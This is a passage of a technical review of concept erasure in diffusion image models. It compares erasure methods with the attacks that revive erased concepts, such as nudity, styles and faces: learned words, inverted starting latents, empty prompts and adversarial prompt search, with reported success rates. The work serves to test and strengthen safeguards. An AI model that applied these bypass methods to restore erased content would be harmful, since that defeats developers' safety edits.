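"Ordinary" in this test also means only similar to latents from other inverted pictures. Rusanovsky and colleagues compare those with latents from pictures of the erased concept, and neither group has to resemble the random noise users normally start from. In the one histogram they print, for a model edited with EraseDiff, the inverted COCO photographs average 24,900, about 18 standard deviations above the average for random noise. A user would essentially never draw such a latent by chance.

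A typical NLL wouldn't show that a latent is random noise, because the formula depends only on the sum of the squared values and ignores their order. Sorting the values of a random latent from smallest to largest would produce a smooth gradient, which a random number generator would practically never generate, but the NLL would stay the same. Inverted latents do have structure that the NLL misses. *There and Back Again* (2024) found that neighbouring values are much more strongly correlated in latents from DDIM inversion than in random noise. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) shows ReNoise latents with a visible outline around a person's head. Such latents can pass the likelihood test and still carry part of the picture into the model.

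Rusanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that inversion may seem too powerful for the task. To check, they cut a photograph of a church into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the result on a model that had erased churches. The PSNR was only 15 decibels, and the NLL rose from about 23,050 for the intact church to 23,890, so inversion doesn't reproduce everything equally well. But a scrambled picture is strange in every respect, whereas a picture of a church consists of walls, windows and sky, which are in the training data of any model trained on buildings. As with learned words, there is no comparison with a model trained without the concept. If such a model reconstructed churches just as well from equally likely latents, the test would provide no evidence about erasure.

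The study shows that all the tested methods leave the path from latent to picture largely unchanged, so a user with the weights and a picture of the concept can get that concept out again. It doesn't show that a model with the concept erased would ever generate it from noise that nobody had prepared.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* assumes that weak traces of a concept survive in some latents, especially after guidance-based erasure, and its tests of that idea come up later. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) addresses the objection more directly. It starts from ordinary random noise instead of a supplied picture and optimises neither the noise nor the prompt, so the model has to produce the concept itself. It reports that standard erasure shrinks the main region of noise that leads to the concept but leaves smaller ones, so a prompt that seems safe with one seed can bring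 the concept back with another.

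## Using prompts, learned words and starting pictures together

An illustrator is making a picture book about her dog. She has taught Stable Diffusion a word for the dog, S\*, from five photographs. She has also drawn a pencil sketch of one page, with the dog on a jetty at the left and a boat at the right. She can use the sketch and the learned word in a single run of the model, with a prompt such as "a watercolour of S\* waiting on a jetty at dusk".

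### One picture from three inputs

1. The program turns the sketch into a partly noised latent, as in any image-to-image run.
2. The software looks up a vector for each word in the sentence. It uses the learned vector for S\* and the model's own table for the rest. The text encoder then processes all of them together.
3. At each step, cross-attention compares every position in the latent with every word. The queries come from the latent, so the sketch influences where each word takes effect. A position inside the pencilled dog should match S\* much better than it matches "jetty".
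4. Guidance, the scheduler and the decoder then do their usual work.

The sketch mostly determines where things go, the learned word what the dog looks like, and the other words the medium and the light. But the settings affect one another. At a low strength, the model has few steps in which to use the learned word to add the dog's markings, while a high strength may leave the dog on the wrong side of the page.

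Guidance compares two predictions, one made with the prompt and one without. The latent affects both, but the text affects only the first. If the user leaves the prompt empty, the two predictions are equal and only the latent steers the picture.

Combining these methods takes no special software. Hugging Face's *Image-to-image* documents one function that accepts a prompt, a starting picture and a strength, and the same program can load learned words from files, which are small and easy to share. Learned words also work in other tools built on the same model. For example, Gal and colleagues used theirs, unchanged, in a program that redraws a chosen part of a picture.

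A learned word can't replace a starting sketch. *Visual Instruction Inversion* (2023) reports that learned words are suited to creating new scenes but not to editing an existing picture. Even with one learned word for the object and another for the style, the results often differed a lot from the original.

In *Inversion-Based Style Transfer with Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2022) combined a learned word with a starting latent to repaint photographs in the style of a single painting. They learned the word in about 20 minutes on one graphics card. To keep a photograph's layout, they added random noise to the photograph, had the model predict that noise, and used the prediction as the starting noise. When they left this step out, buildings in the photographs turned into trees or mountains, because the word had picked up some of the painting's subject along with its style.

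They also asked 87 people to choose between their pictures and those of other methods, mainly by how well the style matched. Ordinary textual inversion won 12% of its comparisons when it worked from text alone, and 38% when it also started from the photograph. The gap suggests that the starting picture helped considerably, although participants didn't compare the two versions directly.

Researchers who study imitation use the same combination. *Adversarial Example Does Good* (2023) tries to protect painters from imitation by slightly altering their pictures. It tests this protection against someone who learns a word for a painter's style and then uses image-to-image to apply that style to a photograph.

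### M-ErasureBench

Most tests of concept erasure use only one kind of input, and the concepts and scoring differ between tests. This makes it hard to compare how well reworded prompts, learned words and starting pictures bring back an erased concept. M-ErasureBench, which Weng and colleagues released in December 2025 and presented at the computer vision conference WACV in March 2026, tests all three on the same erased models.

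Weng and colleagues used ESD, UCE and Receler, a newer method that includes adversarial prompts in its training, to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The concepts were the ten classes of CIFAR-10: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. For each class, they used five short prompts, such as "a photo of" the object, with 30 seeds each. This gives 150 pictures per class, so each average over the ten classes covers 1,500 pictures. They then ran an object detector, GroundingDINO, on every picture. The Concept Reproduction Rate (CRR) is the percentage of pictures in which it detected the object.

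The other tests used pictures made by the original model. For each picture, textual inversion learned a separate word, and DDIM inversion turned the picture into a starting latent. In the white-box tests, Weng and colleagues ran both procedures on the erased model. In the black-box tests, they ran them on the original model and then used the results on the erased one.

The table gives the CRR for prompts and learned words.

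| Input | Original model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 96.1% | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 95.0% | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned word, white-box | not given | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Learned word, black-box | not given | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned word from noisy pictures, black-box | not given | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |

Receler resisted adversarial prompts, the kind of input it was trained against. That resistance carried over partly to white-box learned words, against which it did only moderately well.

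Results also varied widely between objects, which the averages don't show. Automobiles were the hardest to erase. After erasure with any of the three methods, they still appeared in 44% to 59% of pictures when the prompt named them. Weng and colleagues think this is because cars vary so much. With Receler, dogs appeared in 2% of pictures from plain prompts but in 92% with a white-box learned word, while birds rose only from 3% to 18%. A developer who tested Receler only on birds would greatly overestimate how well it works.

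For the last row of the table, Weng and colleagues added a little random noise to the pictures before learning the words. The concept then came back much more often with ESD and UCE, even though noise might be expected to make the learned words worse. They suggest that the noise shifts the meaning of the learned word. If so, ESD and UCE block the concept in the region where a word learned on the original model normally ends up, but not in nearby regions.

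### When the text and the latent pull apart

For inverted latents, Weng and colleagues also varied the prompt, using an empty prompt, "image", "object" and the name of the erased concept.

| Prompt | ESD, white-box | UCE, white-box | Receler, white-box | ESD, black-box | UCE, black-box | Receler, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| "image" | 70.7% | 74.7% | 77.3% | 40.7% | 58.9% | 44.8% |
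| "object" | 55.7% | 47.9% | 56.9% | 53.1% | 36.9% | 54.4% |
| Name of the concept | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |

With an empty prompt and white-box access, erasure had almost no effect. The detector had found the object in only 96.1% of the original pictures, so rates of 93% to 95% afterwards mean that nearly every picture that contained the object still did. The reproduction objection applies fully here. The test was also easy for inversion, because Stable Diffusion had generated all the pictures, and diffusion models reconstruct generated pictures more accurately than photographs.

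In an ordinary model, pairing the word "airplane" with a latent that already holds an airplane should help keep the airplane there. But with ESD and Receler, adding the word lowered the CRR by about 35 percentage points.

Guidance may explain this. After ESD, guidance pushes the image away from airplanes whenever the prompt names them, even if the latent contains one. With an empty prompt, guidance has no difference to amplify, so what ESD taught the model about the word "airplane" would have no effect, and the model would mostly behave as it did before ESD.

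None of the three methods suppresses "object", yet in the white-box tests it lowered the CRR slightly more than the name did for ESD and Receler, and far more for UCE. This is probably because inversion retraces a path accurately only if the model makes nearly the same predictions in both directions. Weng and colleagues sampled with a guidance scale of 7.5, so almost any word can move the picture off that path. The drop from an empty prompt to the name may therefore be mostly a general effect of adding text.

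The black-box results are better evidence that the name has a special effect. In those results, the CRR was 14 points lower with the name than with "object" for ESD, and 26 points lower for Receler. For UCE it was only 2 points lower, which could be chance.

UCE also behaved differently in the white-box test, where naming the concept lowered its score by less than 4 points. This fits UCE's method, which gives the erased name the output of a substitute. If that substitute is fairly neutral, the prediction for "airplane" is close to the one for an empty prompt, so guidance has little difference to multiply. "Object" still has its ordinary meaning. If the model predicts 0.26 for it and 0.2 for an empty prompt, guidance gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.06 = 0.65, which moves the picture much further.

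The same reasoning would explain why the name did lower UCE's rate to 34.7% in the black-box test. Weng and colleagues give one label for each pair of inversion and sampling prompts, so they presumably used the same text for both. The original model would then have computed the latent with the full meaning of "airplane", and the edited model would have had to retrace the path without it. With an empty prompt, the two models agree almost completely, and the CRR was 95.2%.

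ESD's black-box rate with an empty prompt was much lower, at 57.3%. ESD seems to have changed the model's predictions even without text, which is consistent with its critics' reports that it damages unrelated pictures. This change makes ESD more robust here, but developers might not want it.

Weng and colleagues didn't report results for the unmodified model with the same latents and the same four prompts, a comparison that would settle much of this. If that model kept the airplanes when prompted with the name but lost them when prompted with "object", the drop under ESD would be strong evidence that suppression depends on the name. If it lost them about equally with both words, the drop would provide little evidence about erasure.

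A second comparison needs no such control, because essentially only the starting latent changes, while the erased model and the name stay the same. ESD produced the named object in 26.5% of pictures when starting from random noise and in 57.5% when starting from a white-box inverted latent. The rate rose from 18.5% to 91.2% for UCE and from 15.0% to 59.7% for Receler. The starting latent can therefore outweigh the suppression even when the prompt contains the word the developer targeted.

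M-ErasureBench leaves out two combinations that matter to the illustrator. It doesn't start from a partly noised sketch, which is the usual form of image-to-image, and it never combines a learned word with an inverted latent in the same run. An inverted latent with an empty prompt already gives a CRR so close to the maximum that adding a learned word could hardly raise it. The word could raise the CRR more if the run started from a rough sketch, and the result would also be better evidence of what the model itself can still draw.

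### How realistic is white-box access?

Weng and colleagues introduce their black-box tests by remarking that white-box access is "rarely realistic". This is true of hosted models, but white-box access is normal for open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models should therefore plan around the white-box figures for learned words, not the much lower black-box ones.

In the black-box tests, the tester doesn't have the erased model's weights but can still feed it a word vector or a latent. Most hosted services don't allow either, so this situation is less common than the name "black-box" suggests. Weng and colleagues more accurately call it "gray-box" in a poster.

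The figures are still useful for open-weight models if we read them as a measure of effort. The black-box figures describe a casual user who downloads an erased model and loads a learned word that someone else made for the original Stable Diffusion. This user has full access to the weights but doesn't use it. The white-box figures describe someone willing to train the word again on the erased model.

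A latent can come from a different version of the model. Weng and colleagues also computed latents with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used them in the erased copies of version 1.4, again with an empty prompt. The CRR was 89.9% for ESD, 78.1% for UCE and 90.5% for Receler.

They write that these rates are consistently higher than with latents from the original version 1.4, but for UCE the rate fell from 95.2%. They attribute the higher rates to the version 1.5 latents lying outside the region where the erased model learned to suppress the concept. This could be right for ESD and Receler, but it doesn't fit UCE, which solves an equation for words and never trains on latents.

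### Removing the concept during generation

Weng and colleagues also propose a defence, called IRECE (Inference-time Robustness Enhancement for Concept Erasure). It adds a step to the sampling program and needs no further training. For an erased airplane, it works as follows:

1. The program starts denoising as usual. With the settings Weng and colleagues chose, it pauses after ten of the 50 steps.
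2. It collects the cross-attention maps for "airplane" from every layer, enlarges them to the same size and adds them up.
3. It marks every position where the total reaches a threshold, which they set at 0.4.
4. It replaces the latent at the marked positions with fresh random noise, and denoising continues from there.

With M equal to 1 at the marked positions and 0 elsewhere, and ξ for the fresh noise, the new latent is

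z_new = (1 − M) · z_t + M · ξ

If the total is 0.7 at a position on the fuselage and 0.1 in the sky, the program overwrites the fuselage and keeps the sky. The latent is still mostly noise at this stage, so the new patch doesn't stand out, and the model has 40 steps to fill it.

If the program intervenes too early, it disrupts the layout of the whole picture, but if it intervenes too late, the model can't blend the patch into its surroundings, and parts of the object may remain. A low threshold also removes things next to the airplane, and a high one can leave a wing behind.

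In the hardest setting, white-box latents with an empty prompt, IRECE lowered the CRR from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.5% for UCE. In the example pictures, airplanes, birds, deer, ships and trucks mostly disappeared, while cars, cats, dogs, frogs and horses were replaced by something else. The surroundings stayed much the same.

These are large reductions, but Weng and colleagues overstate them by saying that IRECE "restores robustness". All three rates are still higher than those for plain prompts, and UCE's is almost three times as high. Results also varied by object. With ESD, the rate fell to 9% for trucks but was still 63% for cars. The surroundings may be part of the reason, because a model filling a gap in the middle of a road might well put a car there.

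IRECE helped less when the prompt named the concept, reducing ESD's rate from 57.5% to 44.2%. The corresponding result for Receler is unreliable because its figures for frogs, horses and ships are identical to UCE's, both with and without IRECE, which looks like a copying error.

Weng and colleagues say in the main paper that the attention maps come from the original model, but in the supplement they say that the maps come from the erased model in the white-box tests. If IRECE needs the original model, a developer would have to distribute the unerased weights along with the erased ones, which would defeat the purpose of erasing the concept. If the erased model's own maps are good enough, that model can still locate an airplane after the developer has supposedly removed the concept.

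Even with that settled, IRECE would work only if whoever runs the model chose to use it. It's a separate step in the sampling program, like Safe Latent Diffusion, and the weights work without it. The illustrator has no reason to object to it, since it would only affect concepts on the developer's list, but a user who wants an erased concept could run the ordinary program instead. IRECE therefore makes most sense for the operator of a hosted service, who controls the program and could also apply it to uploaded pictures.

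Other recent defences have the same limitation. *DSS* (2026), which suppresses a concept by changing the model's internal features during generation, assumes an adversary who can submit any prompt, try repeatedly and optimise embeddings. Someone who can also edit the sampling program could remove the defence. *TEA* (2026) similarly distinguishes training-based methods, whose erasure persists in the weights, from methods that work on the latent during generation, which also add computation to every query.

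*VisualErase* (2026) tries to close the gap by changing the model's weights. It argues that redirecting a name to another concept doesn't necessarily remove the model's ability to draw the original one. It therefore trains the model's predictions with and without text towards the same replacement, so that using an empty prompt should no longer bypass the edited part of the model. The paper reports robust erasure of styles, celebrities and nudity against seven kinds of attack. Because the change is in the weights, a user can't skip it by choosing a different sampling program.

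## Whether the concept is gone or only avoided

After a developer has erased "church" from an image model, a user who asks for a church might get a picture of a quiet street. The model could have lost the ability to draw churches, or it could still be able to draw them but no longer connect them with the word. The picture doesn't show which, because Stable Diffusion draws a coherent picture even when the prompt is a random string of letters.

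In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) named these two possibilities and looked for tests that tell them apart.

### Avoidance and removal

In guidance-based avoidance, erasure stops a prompt such as "church" from steering the model towards churches, but the model can still draw them. In destruction-based removal, the prompt steers the model much as before, but churches have become so unlikely that it draws the closest thing it still can, perhaps a town hall.

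| Test | Prediction under avoidance | Prediction under removal |
|---|---|---|
| Search for another input that leads to the concept | The concept returns | The search fails |
| Look at what appears in the concept's place | Varied pictures | Much the same thing each time |
| Ask for similar concepts | Most survive | Many suffer damage too |

If the model in the earlier airplane example only avoided the concept, its prediction for "airplane" would fall from 0.3 to 0.2, but some learned vector would still give 0.3. If the concept were gone, no input would give 0.3.

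We can't tell from a method's formula whether the method removes a concept or only avoids it. ESD starts from a formula that suggests removal, because it makes pictures of the concept less probable, but the training program only corrects the prediction for the concept's name. In the tests below, ESD behaves more like a method that avoids the concept.

### Seven methods, tested several ways

Lu and colleagues tested UCE, both versions of ESD and four other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. RECE is a fast method related to UCE that repeatedly looks for embeddings that would still produce the concept and edits those as well. STEREO trains the model against learned words, as described below.

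Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. It adjusts the weights to make the model's noise predictions worse on pictures of the concept. Kumari and colleagues had found that too much of this ruins the model, so Lu and colleagues stopped after 60 steps, or after 10 for two of the objects.

Task Vector first trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

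θ_new = θ − α(θ_tuned − θ)

With α = 1.75, the value they used, a weight that rose from 0.50 to 0.52 in the copy becomes 0.50 − 1.75 × 0.02 = 0.465 in the erased model.

The experiments erased ten objects and three painters' styles, one at a time. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept and, in the last column, the percentage in which it recognised concepts that should have survived. "Prompt search" is an automated search for prompts. In the two "finished" columns, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of the 50 steps, and the model with the concept erased ran the rest.

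| Method | Concept's name | Learned word | Prompt search | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
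| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear to work when tested only with the concept's name. When tested with words learned through textual inversion, UCE and ESD-x lose almost all of their apparent effect, which is consistent with the concept being avoided rather than removed, while gradient ascent loses none.

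The methods that resist learned words also do the most damage to the model's ability to draw other objects. The unmodified model draws these objects recognisably in about 78% of pictures. After UCE the figure is nearly as high, but after STEREO or gradient ascent it is about a third lower.

This suggests that gradient ascent may pass partly because it leaves a model that draws everything badly, but that can't be the whole explanation. The model still draws other concepts recognisably about half the time, but it draws the erased one in fewer than 1% of pictures, even with a learned word.

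A failed search also doesn't prove that the concept is gone. For both gradient ascent and STEREO, Lu and colleagues found cases in which learned words and prompt search failed to bring back a church, but extra noise during sampling succeeded with the same prompt and seed. As with inverted latents, there is no comparison with a model trained without the concept.

### Why thorough erasure costs more

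An image model draws a church's walls, windows and roof with weights it also uses for town halls and castles. A method that changes only how the model responds to the word "church" can leave those weights mostly unchanged. The model can then still draw the parts, and another input may lead it to combine them into a church. To make churches unlikely for every input, a method has to change weights that the model also uses for other buildings.

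How much damage counts as a fault depends on what the developer wants. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's, and conclude that current methods don't offer that much control. When measuring side effects, they count any loss among the other 12 concepts as damage, and they use only 120 pictures for each erased model.

Methods differ in how much they degrade other concepts for the resistance they gain. ESD-u scores less than a point below ESD-x on other concepts, but learned words succeed against it half as often. Task Vector resists learned words as well as STEREO does and preserves other concepts better, although it does worse against prompt search.

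Some of the damage to other objects is also avoidable. In *CoreUnlearn*, Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026) erased ten everyday objects using seven existing methods, with and without an extra loss term that kept the model's predictions for an empty prompt unchanged. For UCE, the extra term raised accuracy on the other objects from 72.6% to 76.8%, and the erased object appeared slightly less often. The term also helped ESD preserve other objects, but the erased object appeared in 15.2% of pictures instead of 9.2%.

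Their own method splits the change that a concept's name makes to the prediction into four components. It alters only the component that varies with the text but not with the starting noise, which they assume carries the concept. The erased object appeared in 9.4% of pictures, and accuracy on the other objects was 87.8%, compared with 90.5% for the original model. These figures come from prompts that name the objects, so they show that ordinary erasure can be less damaging, but not whether robust erasure can do as little damage.

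### One test doesn't predict another

STEREO keeps the concept out of nearly all pictures when the tester uses text or a learned word. But when the original model runs the first ten steps and STEREO finishes the picture, the concept appears 21.2% of the time. The gap is wider for RECE, where the concept appears 7.2% of the time under prompt search and 45.4% of the time when RECE takes over after ten steps.

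The usual objection to starting pictures applies here too, since the original model has already sketched the church. The gradient ascent results partly answer it. Given the same kind of half-made picture, a model erased with gradient ascent produces the concept in only 3.2% of cases, so the sketch alone doesn't put a church in the result. General damage is unlikely to explain the difference between STEREO and gradient ascent, because both damage other concepts about equally. STEREO seems to have kept more of the ability to complete a church. The test is diagnostic rather than a realistic threat, because anyone who can run the original model for ten steps can run it for all 50.

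The inpainting results are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues covered a square in the middle of each picture of the concept and had the erased models fill it in. A classifier then recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the completed pictures, compared with 77.7% for the original model. But the square covered only 19% of the picture (225 × 225 pixels out of 512 × 512), and the classifier was given the whole picture, so it could have recognised a church, for example, from a steeple outside the square. Without a score for pictures in which the square was left blank, we can't tell how much of these results came from what the erased models filled in, or whether the methods failed to remove the concept.

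Lu and colleagues also used CLIP to compare only the filled square with the concept's name. These scores are more informative:

| Model | CLIP score inside the square |
|---|---|
| Original | 29.5 |
| UCE | 26.9 |
| ESD-x | 26.8 |
| RECE | 26.3 |
| Task Vector | 25.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.8 |
| ESD-u | 23.9 |
| STEREO | 22.7 |

Gradient ascent scored 24.3 when the prompt named the concept, which was then almost never visible, so a score of 24.8 here probably means that little of it came back. ESD-u now does better than gradient ascent and Task Vector, although both beat it easily with learned words. Task Vector filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

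Another test adds random noise after every denoising step. If erasure only steers the picture away from churches, the noise may push it back towards one. An accompanying proof shows that if traces of the concept survive in some latents, the chance of reaching them is above zero, but it doesn't estimate that chance. The concept appeared in 30.7% of pictures for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u and 21.9% for UCE, but only 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO.

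Those percentages look higher than they should because the program made 24 versions of each picture and CLIP chose the one closest to the concept. With UCE, the concept still appeared in 4.4% of pictures from plain prompts. If that rate applied equally to every concept, a set of 24 such pictures would have about a 66% chance of including at least one that showed the concept. A fair comparison would also have CLIP choose the closest of 24 pictures from plain prompts.

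Lu and colleagues also tested the prediction about replacements by gradually increasing the strength of erasure and observing what replaced the concept. Gradient ascent and Task Vector often produced the same alternative, while the two versions of ESD produced varied pictures, as the theory predicts. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can also give consistent replacements. For example, UCE and Ablating Concepts can do so because the developer chooses the substitute in advance.

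The evidence fits a scale from avoidance to removal better than two separate classes. UCE and ESD-x are near the avoidance end and gradient ascent is near the removal end, but STEREO's position depends on the test.

### Training against the inputs that work

If some inputs still bring a concept back, a developer can search for them and train the model against what the search finds. Repeating these two steps is a form of adversarial training. In general terms, it solves

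min_θ max_{v ∈ S} R(θ, v)

R(θ, v) measures how strongly the concept appears when a model with weights θ receives the input v. The search looks through a set of inputs S for the v with the highest R, and training then changes θ to lower R for that input.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, wanted erasure to cover other ways of expressing a concept. They argued that a method which only cuts the link between a word and the picture won't recognise a jeep as a kind of car. Receler leaves the original weights alone and adds a small network, the eraser, after each cross-attention layer. Together, these networks have 0.37% as many weights as the U-Net. To erase "airplane", training alternates between two tasks:

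1. The program trains the eraser towards ESD's target, so that the prediction for "airplane" moves away from airplanes.
2. It then freezes the eraser, adds some free vectors to the embedding of "airplane", and adjusts them until the model's prediction matches what the original model would predict for "airplane".

After each search, the program trains the eraser against the vectors that search found. Suppose the original model predicts 0.3 for one number in the latent, and the first round of erasure lowers this to 0.1. The search might find vectors that raise it to 0.28. Training then lowers the prediction for those vectors too, so the next search has to find others.

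Receler also limits where the eraser acts. Cross-attention maps show which positions respond to "airplane", and training penalises any output from the eraser elsewhere. With M equal to 1 at the airplane's positions and 0 elsewhere, o_l for the eraser's output in layer l, and N layers, the penalty is

L_reg = (1/N) Σ ‖o_l · (1 − M)‖²

A boat beside the airplane should therefore remain in the image. The eraser is a separate part, though, so it protects a downloaded model only if the user doesn't remove it.

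*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced AdvUnlearn, which changes the text encoder instead of the U-Net. Adversarial training alone significantly reduced image quality, so the method adds a loss term that preserves the model's output for a set of harmless prompts. Training the encoder made the model more robust than training the U-Net did, and it harmed image quality less. Because the new encoder works in other diffusion models without further changes, developers can add it easily, but users can just as easily put the old one back.

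STEREO searches for learned words that revive an erased concept. The version that Xiang, Zhang and colleagues ran for *VisualErase* has two rounds, each with 200 updates to erase the concept and 3,000 to learn such a word. It then erases one last time.

This searching makes adversarial training slow. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that erasing parachutes took 1.4 seconds with UCE, 2.7 hours with STEREO and 53 hours with AdvUnlearn. *R.A.C.E* (2024), another adversarially trained method, uses a new search because existing ones needed too much computing to run inside a training loop.

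### What the search leaves out

The formula covers only inputs in S. If S contains only texts, training never directly penalises a learned vector that no text can produce. If S also contains vectors, training still never directly penalises a starting latent. Some protection spreads to other inputs because they use the same weights, but the formula doesn't determine how much.

In the clearest example, Xiang and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with several methods and tried to recover it in seven ways, including prompt search, learned words and TINA+. TINA+, developed by largely the same researchers, is a test that inverts a picture into a latent without using text. The table gives the percentage of attempts that recovered the style and the FID on ordinary captions.

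| Model | Name only | Prompt search | Learned word | Text-free inversion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 96 | 60 | 76 | 14.0 |
| ESD | 2 | 32 | 8 | 60 | 14.5 |
| RECE | 18 | 64 | 40 | 72 | 13.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 2 | 44 | 68 | 14.1 |
| STEREO | 0 | 0 | 4 | 46 | 15.8 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.7 |

AdvUnlearn almost completely resists prompt search, but attacks using a learned word succeed nearly half the time. STEREO, which was trained against learned words, resists both but fails against attacks that use latents. When Xiang and colleagues tested STEREO on an erased celebrity's face, the six attacks based on text or learned words had a 0% success rate, while text-free inversion succeeded 94% of the time. Receler showed the same pattern in M-ErasureBench.

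*SuMa* reports that the method from *R.A.C.E*, unlike STEREO, remains vulnerable to learned words.

The learned-word column needs caution because this version of the test is probably weak. It recovered the style from the original model in only 60% of attempts, less often than the name alone did, and from ESD in only 8%, while other researchers brought concepts back from ESD far more often. Each score for this style also rests on only 50 cases, and zero successes in 50 is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%.

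### Showing the model what to draw instead

VisualErase trains the model on pairs of pictures. To erase Van Gogh's style, Xiang and colleagues took 100 pictures in that style and used an image-to-image program to make ten realistic versions of each, with the same objects in the same places. They then trained the model to turn the noised Van Gogh-style picture into its realistic version.

The formula follows from the way noise is mixed in. With z_t for the noised painting and z_ref for the latent of the realistic version, the network should predict

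target = (z_t − √ā_t · z_ref) / √(1 − ā_t)

Suppose one number is 1.0 in the painting and 0.2 in the realistic version, and the noise is −0.5. At ā_t = 0.64, the mixture is 0.5. The target in ordinary training would be −0.5, but the new target is (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.6, or about 0.57. If the sampler subtracts that much noise, it arrives at 0.2, the value in the realistic version.

VisualErase also trains at low noise levels, where a concept is hard to suppress, but the target becomes extreme there. When the image is weighted by 0.98 and the noise by 0.2, the mixture is 0.88 and the target is 3.42, far from the true noise of −0.5, so the network has to treat the brushstrokes as noise.

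Each training step applies the target twice, once with the original prompt and once with an empty one. A further loss keeps the model's predictions for the realistic pictures close to those of the original model. Xiang and colleagues measured what each part contributes:

| Training | Style recovered by text-free inversion | FID |
|---|---|---|
| With the prompt only | 66% | 16.0 |
| With an empty prompt only | 2% | 25.3 |
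| With both | 0% | 22.0 |
| With both, plus the loss that preserves other pictures | 0% | 14.7 |

This supports the earlier explanation of why an empty prompt gets around ESD and Receler. Even when training uses pictures of the concept, most of the model's ability to produce it survives unless training also corrects what the model does without text. The choice of weights also matters. When Xiang and colleagues changed only the key and value matrices of cross-attention, which UCE edits, text-free inversion still recovered the style in 46% of cases. It never recovered the style when they changed only self-attention, through which positions in the picture influence one another.

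VisualErase trains on noised pictures of the concept with an empty prompt, and text-free inversion tests something very similar, so its good results on that test are expected. Its resistance to prompt search and learned words is more surprising, because training included no search for either. Protection may spread more easily from pictures to text than the reverse, but the evidence is limited to one painter's style and one celebrity.

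The results for nudity depend on the detector. Xiang and colleagues combined a vision-language model with NudeNet, a widely used detector of exposed body parts, because NudeNet alone often flagged clothed people and even unrelated objects. With the combined detector, prompt search never succeeded against VisualErase or STEREO, while text-free inversion succeeded in 0% of cases against VisualErase and 47.5% against STEREO. With NudeNet alone, prompt search succeeded in 30.5% of cases against VisualErase and 25.4% against STEREO, and text-free inversion in 19.5% and 97.5%. VisualErase therefore resists text-free inversion much better than STEREO with either detector, but it has no advantage against prompt search. The combined detector is also lenient, as it missed four of the 19 pictures containing nudity in the set used to choose its thresholds.

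For objects, the only evidence is example pictures. Xiang and colleagues erased tench but gave no scores, because the classifier also labelled fishing scenes, blurred shapes and pictures of other fish as tench. Other studies that use tench as a test concept may have the same problem.

### Changing the parts that respond to a concept

Li and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that respond to a concept, by analogy with brain scans that compare a person doing a task with the same person at rest. Their method, CeFlune, records the activity of every linear layer during generation, once with a prompt such as "church" and once with an empty prompt, and averages each over 60 seeds. It selects the layers whose activity over the 50 generation steps shows no significant correlation between the two conditions, and training changes only those layers. For parachutes, it selected six of the model's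 264 linear layers, which together hold about 1% of the model's weights.

The concept was missing from 97% of pictures when Li and colleagues trained the selected layers, compared with 67% to 74% when they trained randomly chosen ones. But the selected layers aren't specific to one concept, because some pairs of concepts from quite different categories shared most of them.

CeFlune also works on newer models. In Stable Diffusion 3, it raised the share of pictures without the concept from 31% to 97%, averaged over six concepts, and in FLUX it reached 93%. It reached only about 75% in Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average CLIP score for ordinary captions fell only from 25.8 to 24.6, but erasing parachutes lowered it to 19.6. Removing Van Gogh's style raised the share of pictures missing other painters' styles from 6% to 23%.

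Li and colleagues then tried to bring the six concepts back from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in five ways. These are the success rates for the three most robust methods:

| Method | Ring-A-Bell (text) | P4D (text) | UnlearnDiffAtk (text) | Supplied picture | Starting latent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CeFlune | 0.0% | 3.3% | 26.6% | 45.0% | 43.5% | 23.7% |
| STEREO | 2.9% | 2.9% | 24.8% | 50.2% | 59.6% | 28.1% |
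| AdvUnlearn | 1.7% | 3.3% | 25.7% | 62.1% | 57.5% | 30.1% |

CeFlune has the lowest average, but it is about level with the other two against text attacks. It leads only against attacks that use pictures or latents, and even there the concept returns almost half the time. The researchers designed the latent test themselves, and it favours the attacker because it starts from a picture of the concept and counts a success if any of several attempts works.

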